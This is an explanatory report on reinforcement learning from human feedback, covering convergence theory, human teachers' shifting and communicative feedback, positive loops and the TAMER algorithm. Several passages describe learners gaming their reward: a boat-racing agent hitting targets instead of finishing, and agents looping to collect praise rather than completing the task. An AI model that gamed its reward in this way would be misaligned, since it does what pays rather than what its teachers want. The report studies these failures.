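# Can reinforcement learning from a human teacher converge to the policy the teacher prefers when the reward is not fixed?

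## What is fixed in ordinary reinforcement learning, and what is not when a person teaches?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called a reward. Over many steps it adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the rewards before training starts, and the rule stays the same throughout.

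Less commonly, a person watches the learner and supplies the reward signal, by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval, or by saying "good" or "bad". *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) lists robots, Tetris, a simulated cooking task and a text-based online community among the settings where this has worked. The method is attractive because the teacher need not know how to program, or even how to do the task, so long as they can tell good behaviour from bad. But a person's feedback does not follow a fixed rule. The teacher may approve less often as the learner improves, or may have a change of mind, possibly because of the learner's own behaviour.

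In ordinary reinforcement learning theory, what it means for a learner to "end up" with a behaviour depends on the assumption that the reward never changes. This section therefore explains that theory before asking whether a learner can still end up with the behaviour its teacher prefers when the reward does change.

### A corridor with three cells

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines an MDP by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that P depends only on the current state and action.

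A small example is enough for most of what follows. Three cells lie in a row: A, B and Goal. In A or B, the learner can step left or right. If it steps left in A, it hits a wall and stays in A. If it steps right in B, it reaches Goal and the run ends. The reward is 1 for entering Goal and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.9.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards along a run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. From A, two steps right give a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Bumping into the wall once beforehand lowers the return to 0.81, because the reward arrives one step later. If γ were 0, the learner would be myopic, meaning that only the next reward would count, and the two actions in A would tie at zero.

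Three further quantities describe how good things are under a given policy:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected return from s onwards.
- Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy after that.
- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's own average in that state.

Suppose the learner chooses its direction by tossing a fair coin at every step. Then V is about 0.65 in A and 0.79 in B. Stepping right in B has a Q of 1, so its advantage is about +0.21. Now suppose the learner always goes right. The action still has the same reward and a Q of 1, but its advantage is 0 because V in B has risen to equal Q. This change in advantage matters a good deal when people give the feedback.

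A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to go right in both cells, which can be calculated from P, R and γ alone, before any learner exists. If entering Goal gave a reward of −1 instead of +1, the optimal policy would be never to enter it. If "left" in B led to Goal and "right" led back to A, "left" would be the best action in B, even though the reward for entering Goal was unchanged.

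All this assumes that R and P are Markovian and stationary, meaning that neither depends on history or changes with time. Under these conditions, according to Ding, there is sure to be an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

### What convergence means when the reward stays put

Q-learning is the classic method for a learner that does not know P. It keeps a table of estimates of Q and corrects one entry after each step:

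Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error to correct. If every entry in the table starts at zero and α = 0.5, the first step right from B gives a reward of 1 and moves that entry to 0.5. The next step right from A gives no reward, but it leads to B, where the largest entry is now 0.5, so the entry for stepping right from A moves halfway to 0.9 × 0.5 and becomes 0.225. In this way the value of reaching Goal spreads backwards along the corridor. In the limit, the entries for stepping right are 1 in B and 0.9 in A, and both entries for stepping left are 0.81.

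Ding gives the conditions under which the table reaches these limits with probability 1. The MDP must be finite and discounted, with bounded rewards. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action, the learning rates must sum to infinity and their squares must have a finite sum (the Robbins–Monro condition). Roughly, the corrections must be large enough in total to overcome any bad starting estimate and shrink fast enough for chance variation to average out. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) adds that the infinite-sum condition already implies that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

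The table converges, but the learner's behaviour does not settle on the optimal policy, because the learner has to keep revisiting poor actions. The optimal policy picks the action with the highest entry in each state.

The limit is the table Q\* that solves

Q\*(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q\*(s′,a′) ]

with the sum running over next states s′. Everything on the right-hand side apart from Q\* itself belongs to the statement of the problem. So the destination exists before the learner has taken a single step. If R changed from week to week, each week would have its own Q\*. If R depended on what the learner currently tends to do, this would no longer be the right equation.

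Policy-gradient methods instead write the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters and nudge the parameters in whatever direction raises the expected return. Their convergence guarantee is generally weaker. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved convergence to "a locally optimal policy", meaning one that no small adjustment improves, though a large adjustment might improve it a lot.

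Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example in which policy gradient gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. There are two states, left and right. Staying in the left state costs 1 per period, staying in the right state costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. For a discount factor γ above 0.5, the best plan is to go right and stay there. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing "right" regardless of the current state. When θ is small, a rare trip to the right costs 2 and is almost always followed by a trip back for another 2. Raising θ slightly therefore increases the expected cost, so gradient descent moves θ down to 0, even though θ = 1 is optimal.

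The restriction to one shared probability causes these traps. Bhandari and Russo show that they disappear in a finite MDP if the learner can set its action probabilities freely in each state and training starts cover the states that matter. In practice, learners rarely have that freedom, because in large problems many states and actions must share parameters. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* that sharing can create exponentially many inferior local maxima in the worst case. In one of their examples, with a single state and four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, the standard method settles on the action worth 8.

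So reinforcement learning can converge to a policy that is not the best one, even when no human is involved. The shortfall in that example can still be measured, 8 against 9, because training does not change the reward function.

### Taking the reward function away

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, deliberately removed the reward function. A reward function and the rest of the MDP together determine a set of optimal policies, so a coded reward would have taken some control over the learner's behaviour away from the human trainer, and they wanted the trainer to have full control. They therefore used an "MDP\R", a term from Abbeel and Ng for an MDP with states, actions and dynamics but no reward function R. The trainer alone decides what counts as optimal and can teach any behaviour that the learner's model can represent. Knox and Stone's own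 algorithm, TAMER, predicts the trainer's signal and takes the action with the highest prediction. They list as one benefit that lay users can teach the policies they prefer, "even changing the desired policy if they choose".

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes many systems that add the person's signal to an existing reward function, and some that use human feedback as the only source of reward. The question of whether learning converges to the teacher's preferred policy arises most clearly in the second group.

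*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) places the reward function "in the human teacher's mind". A person can teach without having a finished table of numbers in mind, as that phrase suggests, so it is safer to distinguish three things: the teacher's standard, which is the criterion they judge by; the target policy, which is the behaviour that standard picks out; and the feedback they send, which is all the learner receives. For example, a teacher whose standard is "get to Goal quickly" might press the approval key for every step right, press it only on arrival, or never press it and instead press the other key for every step left. The feedback differs greatly between these cases, although the standard and the target policy are the same.

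When feedback and target are separate, a learner can do perfectly on one and badly on the other. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone distinguish the task objective, which belongs to the trainer, from the learner's own objective, which has to be defined in terms of the feedback because the learner has nothing else to go on. In Tetris, the trainer might want to clear as many lines as possible or to stack the blocks as far to the right as they will go, but the learner can't see which. It fits a model to the feedback, uses that model in place of R, and looks for the policy with the highest return. Knox and Stone call that policy "MDP-optimal" and the policy that does best on the trainer's task "task optimal". This report uses the terms feedback-optimal and task-optimal, to contrast the signal with the purpose behind it.

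In the corridor, a feedback-optimal policy can differ from the one the teacher wants. If the teacher approves only of arrival at Goal, a learner with γ = 0.9 that models this feedback correctly will go right in both cells, as the teacher wants. For a myopic learner with γ = 0 and the same feedback, both actions in A have a predicted value of zero, so bumping into the wall indefinitely is also feedback-optimal. Both learners model the feedback correctly, and only the designer's choice of γ differs. This is why Knox and Stone, in their 2014 article, treat the choice of learning objective as the main thing to investigate.

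Coded rewards have this problem too. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi mention a boat-racing agent that got more reward by hitting targets along the track than by heading for the finish. An engineer who sees this can rewrite the reward function and restart training, whereas a live teacher has to correct the agent during training by giving more feedback.

A convergence theorem like the one for Q-learning therefore shows, at best, that the learner reaches the feedback-optimal policy. Showing that this policy is also the target takes a separate argument, and would even if the teacher always gave the same feedback for the same behavior.

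### Three ways for the reward to move

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Human* notes that the reward function and the optimal solution are both fixed in standard reinforcement learning, but that both may change with a human user, because users change their minds. It concludes that methods built for a fixed reward "will be useless" in that setting. This seems too strong. A teacher who occasionally presses the wrong key, but whose average response to each action stays the same, does little harm, because shrinking learning rates average out that sort of noise. When the average response does change, what the learner could converge to depends heavily on how the change came about.

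A teacher's feedback can change even when their standard does not. Knox and Stone conjectured in 2009, without testing it, that human feedback is "a moving target" because the trainer expects more before giving the same approval as the learner gets better. They describe this as the trainer raising their standards, but only the amount of praise per action has to change. The behaviour the trainer is aiming at can stay the same throughout. Li and colleagues suggest another reason feedback changes, which is that people get tired of pressing buttons. Trainers in several studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. Li and colleagues also describe an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, based on the assumption that praise for the right action fades to zero as the learner becomes certain to take it. The advantage behaved the same way in the corridor, where its value for stepping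 right in B went from +0.21 to 0.

With this kind of teacher, the learner has a definite target policy to converge to, but R is no longer fixed. The feedback depends on the learner's current policy as well as on the state and action, so the Q-learning theorem no longer applies as stated. Whether the learner reaches the target policy depends on how it interprets the feedback. If its policy stops changing only because the teacher has stopped giving feedback, it may not have reached the target.

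Now suppose that the teacher's standard itself drifts, for reasons unconnected with the learner. On Monday the teacher wants the learner at Goal. On Thursday, because Goal is being repainted, the teacher wants it to wait in A. Each day has its own target policy, and the sequence of targets need not have a limit. If the drift stops and the feedback from then on behaves like a fixed reward function, ordinary convergence is possible again, because the Q-learning theorem holds from any starting table, including one learned under the old standard. But it may take a long time, because the shrinking learning rates that made convergence possible also slow relearning. If a learner averages all the judgements it has received on an action, and 1,000 of them came under the old standard, it needs another 1,000 under the new one to get halfway. If the drift never stops, there is no final policy to reach,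 and the learner can at best stay close behind the current target.

The hardest case is influence, where the learner's behaviour changes the teacher's standard. Suppose two identical teachers both start out wanting the learner at Goal. The first teacher's learner goes there promptly, and the teacher's preference stays the same. The second teacher's learner lingers in A for weeks, and the teacher gradually comes to like having it there. Both teachers end up content, though their learners do different things. The second learner converged to its teacher's preferred policy by the standard the teacher holds at the end, but failed by the standard the teacher started with. Choosing between those standards is a question about values, which a convergence theorem can't settle.

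The ordinary theory also relies on a target that exists before learning starts, and there is no such target when the learner influences the teacher's standard. Suppose the teacher's next standard u′ depends on the current standard u and the learner's policy π, so that u′ = g(u, π). We can still look for an equilibrium, a pair (u, π) in which π is the best policy under u and u doesn't change while the learner follows π. The two teachers have each reached such a pair, so there can be several, and which one a learner reaches may depend on how it behaved early on, when it knew least.

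All of this can look the same to the learner. Suppose the approval for stepping right in B drops from one key press per visit to none over an afternoon. The teacher may be satisfied, in which case the learner should carry on. The teacher may no longer want the learner at Goal, in which case it should stop going there. Or the teacher may have lost interest in Goal because of something the learner did, and then it is unclear what "should" refers to. The record of key presses is identical in all three cases, so any algorithm that responds correctly has to use an assumption about the teacher that does not come from that record.

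## Can a person's feedback be maximised as if it were reward?

The simplest assumption a designer can make about a teacher is that every key press is a reward. The learner then uses the feedback in place of r in the Q-learning rule, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that for this to be legitimate, the feedback must be stationary and the teacher must intend the learner to maximise it.

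People often break both conditions. Their feedback on a step depends on how the learner has been behaving, so the reward for the same step changes as the learner improves. They also tend to use praise to mark a step as correct, without working out what a learner would do to maximise praise. Such a learner can often collect more praise by repeating a loop than by finishing the task.

### The same step can earn praise or a scolding

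MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on the learner's policy by having people train a virtual dog. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks, and asked them to teach the dog to walk across a grid to a yellow cell as fast as possible while avoiding the green cells. After each step, the participant set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing" at zero, to praise and treats.

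The dog had three routines. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched three runs. In the first two, the participant's group determined which routine the dog followed. In the third, every dog followed the "alright" routine, whatever feedback it had received. All participants therefore judged the same first step from the same cell, and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

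| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the first step of the third run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, and everyone else tended to punish it. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others, but the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ reliably from each other. These results are good evidence that improvement can lead people to reward an action they would otherwise punish, but they give no evidence that people punish a decline more than a lack of progress.

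The experimenters told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have led them to compare its actions with its past behaviour more than they would in ordinary teaching. Each participant also saw only one history, so the experiment did not show a single teacher changing their feedback over time. Even so, a fixed reward function would have to give the step one number, and the groups' feedback on it differed even in sign.

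Suppose a learner starts out like the bad dog and then learns the detour. If its teacher behaves like these participants, the teacher gives the first step of the detour about +10 while it is new and about −18 once it is a habit. If the learner averages all this feedback into one estimate, that estimate depends as much on the learner's own history as on the step. The change in the learner's behaviour has shifted the mean feedback itself, so the difference will not average out as noise would.

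In the dog's case the later punishment is at least useful, since the detour is not the best route. Fading praise for a step that is already right causes more trouble. Suppose the teacher in the corridor gives +1 for every step right, then stops once the learner goes right every time. Q-learning keeps updating, now on rewards of 0, and its entries for stepping right sink towards 0 until bumping into the wall in A looks just as good. If the learner then starts bumping into the wall, the teacher will probably resume the praise, and the cycle can repeat.

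MacGlashan and colleagues simulated a teacher of roughly this kind, a program whose feedback measured how much each action improved on the learner's current behaviour. Q-learning had trouble learning from this feedback for most of the training, and in 14% of runs it still performed badly after 100 attempts at the task.

Trainers in several studies gave less feedback as training went on. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal expected the same in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, but found that feedback increased. Their participants gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they noticed it was helping. The rate of feedback can evidently rise or fall depending on how the teacher sees the learner, and a learner that treats feedback as stationary will misinterpret either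 change.

### Praise as a message

The experiment by Thomaz and colleagues also shows how much what a teacher means by a reward can differ from how the algorithm uses it. Eighteen people played a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. She had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Even this small kitchen has around 10,000 states. Sophie learned by Q-learning with γ = 0.75. The players could not tell her what to do, but they could use the mouse to send her a number between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it, though the algorithm ignored this and treated every message as ordinary reward.

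Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Since an empty bowl or tray on a shelf is not an achievement to reward, Thomaz and colleagues interpreted these rewards as hints about what to pick up next. For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had last used. Many players said in interviews that they had been trying to guide her. Q-learning instead credits the reward to whatever Sophie has just done, such as putting down the flour, because it cannot represent a hint about a future action.

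Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied this difference directly in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct, since his parents rewarded it. A reinforcement learner draws the first conclusion. Ho and colleagues asked which conclusion teachers expect learners to draw.

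People who receive feedback seem to interpret it as a message, at least when it is punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment that communicates the message to work as well as a harmful one. If punishment were only an incentive, a harmless one should hardly work.

Either conclusion leads the child to use the toilet, because there is only one action to teach. In a task with several steps, the two conclusions can lead to quite different behaviour.

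### When a loop pays better than the goal

Suppose the teacher in the corridor gives +1 for stepping right in A, +1 for stepping right in B, −0.5 for stepping left in B, and nothing for bumping into the wall. The teacher clearly means that right is good and left is bad. But a learner that walks back and forth between A and B receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per round trip and can repeat this forever, whereas entering Goal ends the run and the feedback. This is a positive circuit, a repeatable loop of behaviour with positive total feedback.

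Whether the loop beats the goal depends on γ. In B, finishing is worth 1. Turning back and looping forever is worth

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

This exceeds 1 when γ² + γ > 1.5, which means when γ is above about 0.82.

| γ | Finishing from B | Turning back and looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
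| 1 | 1 | grows without limit |

With γ = 0.99, the teacher would have to give more than 24.6 for entering Goal to make finishing worthwhile. With γ = 1, no finite reward would be enough. The teacher could instead punish stepping left more harshly. If the punishment were −1, each round trip would total zero and the learner would finish at any γ. But the teacher would have to know this, and find and cancel every such loop in the task.

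Ho and colleagues used these loops to tell the two kinds of teaching apart. A teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward should avoid creating positive loops, while one who is only signalling right and wrong has no reason to. In their task, a dog should follow a path up the left side and along the top of a nine-tile garden to reach a house. Participants saw 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible step, and gave each dog feedback ranging from a shock to a biscuit. They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback, such as two scoldings followed by two praises, to no feedback at all. These judgements let Ho and colleagues count a loop as positive only if the participant thought a dog would find it worthwhile.

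Of 39 participants, 36 created at least one positive circuit, a loop that earned the dog a net positive reward. One such loop went up the path, down through the garden and back to the start. It earned the dog an average net reward of 1.20, where a biscuit is worth 1 and a shock −1.

One objection is that putting physical and verbal feedback on the same scale may have muddled the result, because people may think of a biscuit as an incentive and "Good dog!" as a message. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants, half of whom could give only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half only verbal. The counts were 36 of 40 for physical feedback and 35 of 40 for verbal. A more serious objection is that each dog took only one step, so no participant could see a dog exploit a loop and correct it. In further experiments, people taught a single dog that improved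 over time, and then taught actual learning programs, some of which did maximise reward. Ho and colleagues report that the strong bias towards communication held in all of these experiments.

However, participants did not all use feedback to send the same message. In the first experiment, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 based their feedback on the tile the dog stepped onto, so they rewarded any step onto the path, even a step backwards. A dog trained by one of these 16 could pace up and down the path and receive praise at every step.

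### Turning up the discount factor

Three years before Ho and colleagues' first results, Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* described the positive circuits problem and suggested that it arises because teachers praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 people who had trained learners to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive feedback than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their learners could not clear ten lines in a game. In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most players gave more positive rewards than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie could do much right.

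Generous teachers make positive circuits more likely, but a circuit is positive whenever the praise on the way forward outweighs the punishment on the way back. The participants in Ho and colleagues' first experiment used reward and punishment about equally, with an average of −0.03, and nearly all of them still created circuits.

Knox and Stone tested the effect of the discount factor, γ, in two ways. They first used feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. They built a fixed model of each person's feedback, which predicted the feedback for any state and action, and gave it to a reinforcement learner as its reward function. The learner ended with the worst possible score under all 19 models with γ = 1, and under 18 of them with γ = 0.99. Yet for every trainer, the learner collected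 more predicted feedback per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though it did the task worse.

The people whose feedback produced those 19 models had been training a myopic learner, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people taught live, with γ set beforehand. Forty-two participants taught a simulated robot to find its way through a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. A planning algorithm recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, using the latest model of the trainer's feedback. This kept the robot's behaviour close to feedback-optimal throughout, so slow learning alone could not explain a failure. Training ended after the robot reached the goal five times, or after 300 steps.

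Performance fell steadily as γ rose. The group sizes and significance tests that Knox and Stone report imply that the robot reached the goal all five times for all 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. These groups are small, and the drop between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily be chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006).

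At the end of training, the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers (83%) contained at least one positive circuit. Knox and Stone's later articles give this figure as 66.7% in one place and 86.6% in another. The 66.7% looks like a mix-up, because in the original paper it is the share of trainers who gave mostly positive feedback. Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback also created a positive circuit.

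Teachers who succeeded at high values of γ adapted by giving a larger share of punishment, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group remarked that the reward key got little response and only the punishment key worked. So a person can learn to teach a reward maximiser, but it is much harder, because they have to anticipate what the learner could gain by repeating a step instead of judging whether the step was good.

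### Letting the goal lead back to the start

Loops beat the goal in these experiments partly because reaching the goal ends the feedback, so a learner that receives mostly praise loses further reward by finishing. Reinforcement learning distinguishes episodic tasks, which end at certain states, from continuing tasks, which go on indefinitely, and a designer can often turn one into the other. Suppose the learner in the corridor returns to A when it enters Goal, and the feedback continues. Now both actions in B lead to A. Stepping right brings +1 and stepping left brings −0.5, and everything that follows is the same, so right is better by 1.5 at every γ below 1.

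A more general argument covers teachers who are too generous. In a continuing task, adding a constant c to the feedback for every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their ranking does not change. In an episodic task, a policy that finishes early collects fewer of these bonuses, so a uniformly more generous teacher makes finishing less attractive.

Letting the task continue after Goal does not remove every harmful loop. Consider a longer corridor of A, B, C and Goal, where the teacher praises the learner for leaving A and gives no other feedback. Going back and forth between A and B earns praise every second step, while going through Goal and back to A earns it every third. A learner that maximises feedback therefore never reaches Goal.

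Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with the robot returning to the start whenever it reached the goal. The robot reached the goal all five times for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99, and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The low figure at γ = 1 is expected, because an undiscounted sum over an endless task has no finite value to compare. Below γ = 1, the choice of γ made no significant difference to success. The relation between praise and performance also became more sensible, since for γ up to 0.9 the successful robots had received proportionally more praise than those that failed, while the reverse was true in the episodic maze.

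Comparing the two experiments directly is a little risky because they used different participants at different times. At γ = 0, switching to a continuing task makes no difference to the learner, but the second set of trainers still did somewhat worse there, though not significantly. A third experiment gives a fairer comparison. Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to an episodic or a continuing version of the maze, with γ = 0.99 in both, and added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. In an episodic task without a pit, a teacher can succeed by punishing every step, because the learner will look for the quickest way to end the punishment. The same strategy drives the learner into the pit when there is one. Far more trainers in the continuing version got their robot to the goal ten times (p < 0.0001), with 15 and 16 trainers in the two groups.

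A designer could avoid these problems by setting γ to 0, which worked for all ten trainers in the episodic maze. But a far-sighted learner can learn the purpose of the task as well as the steps, so it may find another way when the usual path is blocked.

### Learners that plan only nearby

The algorithm in the maze could update all 30 cells dozens of times per step. Larger problems have too many states for that, and most reinforcement learning algorithms, including Q-learning, mainly update states near the ones the learner has visited. To test how this affects learning from human feedback, Knox and Stone replaced the full planner with one that simulated possible 40-step paths from the robot's current position and updated only the cells along those paths.

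In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, the local planner did much worse than the full planner, which had done well there. The robot first reached the goal after a median of 250 steps with the local planner, compared with 70 with the full planner. The local planner also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains much of the difference, since even four times as many updates would have deepened its exhaustive search by less than one step.

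Their explanation again relies on human feedback being mostly positive. Every cell starts with a value of 0, and feedback tends to raise the values of the cells around the robot first. Distant cells stay at 0, so the robot remains in the familiar area, where the values are higher, and those same cells receive still more updates. The robot can get stuck this way even if no circuit is feedback-optimal and going to the goal would bring it more praise, because it has never learned the goal's value.

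A learner that kept trying every action everywhere, as the Q-learning theorem requires, would eventually get out of this trap, but a human teacher makes that condition hard to meet. The usual way to encourage exploration is to start all the values high, so that the learner seeks out places it has not visited. But Knox and Stone argue that the learner would then spend a long time doing things the teacher has already discouraged, and would appear unable to learn. The model of the teacher's feedback also keeps changing during training. Resetting the values to high ones after each change would erase what the learner has learned, but without resets the encouragement to explore soon wears off.

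In the episodic version of the maze with the pit, the local planner unexpectedly did better than the full one (p = 0.037 for full success). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, the learner that was worse at maximising its feedback was better at doing what the teacher wanted, which is a fairly strong sign that the feedback was the wrong thing to maximise in that setting.

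### Where it has worked

People have nevertheless trained learners successfully by treating feedback as reward. MacGlashan and colleagues cite two cases. Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a program that learned how to interact in an online chat room from the feedback of many users, and Pilarski and colleagues used a person's feedback to train the controller of a prosthetic arm. In Sophie's Kitchen, too, 17 of the 18 players taught the task successfully despite the misdirected hints.

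These systems had short horizons. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors of earlier projects and found 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie, whereas designers of ordinary reward functions rarely go below 0.9. The prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second (200 steps) away kept only about 13% of its weight (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Cobot and the arm also had continuing tasks, with no final state for the learner to avoid.

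A short horizon makes teaching easier, because the feedback only has to be consistent over a short stretch of behaviour. In the corridor, a learner with γ = 0.7 would finish even though the teacher had left a loop with net positive reward. With a longer horizon, every loop the learner can reach has to yield less reward than the behaviour the teacher wants.

The average feedback for each step must also stay roughly the same as the learner improves, and a short horizon does not guarantee that. Cobot's users, like some other trainers, gave less feedback over time, so even a successful case may not have had stationary feedback. Lowering γ to 0 removes the circuits, but if the teacher praises the detour while it is new and punishes it once it is a habit, a myopic learner still receives contradictory feedback for the same step.

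## Does the learner reach the target if it treats feedback as a label on each action?

A teacher who presses the approval key after a step right may simply mean "that was the correct step". A learner that reads the key press this way only has to work out which action the teacher rates highest in each state and take it. It doesn't add up future praise, so positive circuits are no longer a problem. The corridor teacher who gave +1 for stepping right and −0.5 for turning back in B still rates "right" highest in both cells, so this learner walks to Goal.

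### TAMER, one step at a time

TAMER, the algorithm that Knox and Stone published in 2009, treats a teacher's feedback as a direct label on the learner's recent behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner has to work out which of its many past actions deserve credit for a reward. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive teacher has already considered an action's long-term effects when they press a key a moment later, so the learner doesn't need to look ahead itself. They conclude that learning from these labels is a supervised learning problem, which means fitting a model to examples with known answers.

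The model, Ĥ(s,a), predicts the feedback the teacher would give for action a in state s. At every time step the learner does the following:

1. It adds up the feedback h that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with its prediction for the action it just took, and moves the prediction part of the way towards h.
3. It looks at the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction (a "greedy" choice).

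Suppose the teacher in the corridor gives +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left. All predictions start at 0, and each update corrects half the error. The learner first tries left in A, and the −1 lowers its prediction for left to −0.5. The prediction for right is still 0, so the learner tries right next, receives +1 and raises that prediction to 0.5. It now prefers the correct action in A without having to wait, as it would in Q-learning, for the value of Goal to spread backwards.

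In step 2, the learner ignores silence because the teacher may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because they are satisfied. TAMER's predictions therefore don't change when praise stops, which avoids part of the problem that fading praise causes for Q-learning.

In fast tasks, several actions may go by before the teacher can press a key. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit from each key press over recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the teacher was reacting to each one. In Mountain Car, the task with a simulated car between two hills, an action lasted about 150 milliseconds, and they assumed a reaction time anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. Some credit goes to the wrong action every time, but over many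 key presses the action the teacher keeps reacting to should stand out.

### Only the order has to be right

The model does not have to predict the size of the feedback correctly. If H(s,a) is the feedback the teacher would really give, Knox and Stone's condition is that, in each state,

Ĥ(s,a₁) > Ĥ(s,a₂) exactly when H(s,a₁) > H(s,a₂).

A learner that chooses greedily needs even less than this, because only the highest-rated action in each state affects its behaviour. A teacher who gives 10 for "right" and 9 for "left" teaches the same policy as one who gives 1 and −1. The ratings don't have to be comparable across states either, because the learner never adds them together.

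This condition only ensures that the learner does what the feedback favours. For that to be the target policy, the teacher must also give the target action the highest feedback in every state the learner reaches. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe this assumption in terms of values, saying that TAMER treats the feedback as roughly Q(s,a) for a fixed ideal policy the teacher has in mind. If the teacher in the corridor gave these values as feedback, "right" in A would get 0.9 and "left" 0.81, so the greedy choice would be correct. But if the teacher approves only of arrival at Goal, TAMER, like any myopic learner, has no basis for choosing in A.

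The learner also has to try the right action. Knox and Stone found that always choosing the action with the highest predicted feedback is enough, because a good teacher punishes each undesired action until its prediction drops below that of another, which the learner then tries. They add that this fails if there are actions the teacher doesn't know about or can't judge. Praise could cause a similar failure. If the teacher rewards a needless detour because it is better than what came before, the detour's prediction rises above those of the untried routes, and the learner will keep taking it until the teacher starts to punish it.

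No teacher can label every position in Tetris, so Knox and Stone's model describes each move by its features and gives each feature a weight. A key press on one move then changes the predictions for similar moves. This greatly reduces labelling, but the features limit what anyone can teach. If a model used the same two numbers, one for "left" and one for "right", in both A and B, feedback could not teach it to go right in A and left in B. Richer models can represent more policies but have more to learn. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of TAMER by Warnell and colleagues that learns Atari games from the pixels on the screen, using a network trained beforehand to compress the image. Its learners played better than their trainers. *CueLearner* (2025) nevertheless states that the main drawback of TAMER and other methods that learn a reward function from people is the large number of human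 annotations they can require.

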